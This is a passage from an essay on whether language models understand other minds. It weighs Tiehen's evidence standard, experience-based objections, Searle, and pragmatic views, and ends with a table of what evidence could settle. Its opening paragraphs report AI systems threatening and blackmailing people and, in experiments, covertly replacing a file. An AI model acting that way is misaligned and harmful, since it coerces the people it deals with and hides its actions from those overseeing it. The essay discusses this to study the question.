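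Tiehen supports the argument by predicting that models that understood minds would use this understanding all the time, to threaten, plead and bargain for what they wanted. Tiehen finds little sign of this. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but did not act on the threat. Tiehen writes that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be much better evidence of theory of mind than any test score.

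Models have since done things of this kind in experiments, such as blackmailing Kyle Johnson and secretly replacing the file. The blackmail could have followed a familiar plot, so it is weaker evidence of understanding than Tiehen's standard suggests. The prediction also assumes that manipulating people would serve a model's goals. Many people understand others very well and seldom threaten anyone, so a model that never makes threats may lack either the understanding or the motive.

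### Does understanding require experience?

Another objection is that a model only imitates understanding because it has no experiences. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, a position paper from 2025, argues that researchers confuse sophisticated pattern matching with real cognition and miss the difference between simulation and experience. It treats human-level scores on laboratory tests as mimicry and recommends studying what people and AI systems each contribute when they interact, instead of testing the AI alone.

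Studying interaction is sensible, since o3 persuaded people without working out their mental states. But the objection about experience confuses having a mental state with representing someone else's. Priya can know that Tom is thirsty without being thirsty herself. She has been thirsty before, though, and if people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position, a system that has never felt anything might be missing something essential. This argument is more plausible for pain or grief than for Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket, because it is not obvious that having a belief feels like anything.

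Van Dijk and colleagues think the demand for "real" understanding is empty unless someone explains what it adds. If we replaced the man in the Chinese room with a fluent Chinese speaker, nobody outside would notice the difference. They argue that we attribute mental states to people because doing so is useful, and that the same reason can justify attributing them to a language model. A user who says a model has confused two requests can explain its mistake and decide what to type next. Engineers working on a Mars rover, however, do better with a physical description of it.

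Searle had already answered a similar objection by saying that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Another difficulty for the pragmatic view is that usefulness varies with the purpose. Van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists, unlike people in everyday life, may have reasons to avoid mental terms, for instance if the terms fit badly with what is known about the brain. A model could then understand intentions for its users' purposes but not for a neuroscientist's. A description that works in ordinary cases can also fail badly in unusual ones. People who had seen davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, pass the standard popcorn story would have wrongly expected it to cope with a transparent bag.

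Keller and Eisenmann defend the possibility of machine understanding more directly. They argue that sceptics treat thought as all or nothing, and so take any mistake a person would avoid as proof that a model has none. People also differ in how well they understand others, and nobody concludes that the less skilled lack a theory of mind. This is a good objection to drawing sweeping conclusions from one failed story. But the pattern of a model's mistakes is more informative than its total score, because two systems can get the same number of answers right for different reasons, and placing both at 80% on a scale would hide this.

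### What more evidence could settle

Keller and Eisenmann also describe a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues (2026) that separates accounts of understanding based on abilities from those based on internal models. A machine can understand in one sense but not the other. The comparison below adds the other positions.

| What understanding someone's intentions requires | Could evidence settle whether a model has it? |
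|---|---|
| Right answers and suitable actions in a wide range of new cases | Yes |
| One causal model of the mind behind its predictions, explanations and actions | Largely, by combining varied tests with experiments on the model's internals |
| Behaviour that we predict better by crediting the model with beliefs about other minds | Yes, for a particular purpose |
| The physical powers that produce understanding in a brain | Not by testing what the model says or does |
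| Experience of mental states | Not with any method that researchers agree on |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. If a model trained only on text could reliably predict the results of interventions that its training data did not describe, that would be strong evidence against Tiehen's claim that text can't teach causes. The claim would become more plausible if such models kept failing however much text they were trained on. Researchers can also find out whether a model that passes every test uses one set of principles throughout or many narrow ones.

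Other disagreements would remain even if a model passed every test. Suppose researchers found a single causal model of the mind inside a language model and showed that all the language model's answers about people depended on it. Van Dijk and colleagues would not object to calling this understanding, but Searle would. They would agree about what the language model does and how, so further tests of it wouldn't settle their disagreement. They would mean different things by "understand", and Searle's meaning also depends on how brains produce minds, which nobody yet knows.

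Which meaning of "understanding" matters depends on why someone is asking. A family court considering using a model to summarise parents' statements would need to know whether the model would misjudge a mother who had acted under threat. Whether the model had ever felt fear would matter only if lacking that experience led it to make mistakes. But someone who confides in a chatbot after a death may want to know whether it feels for them, and a perfect score on every test would not answer that.
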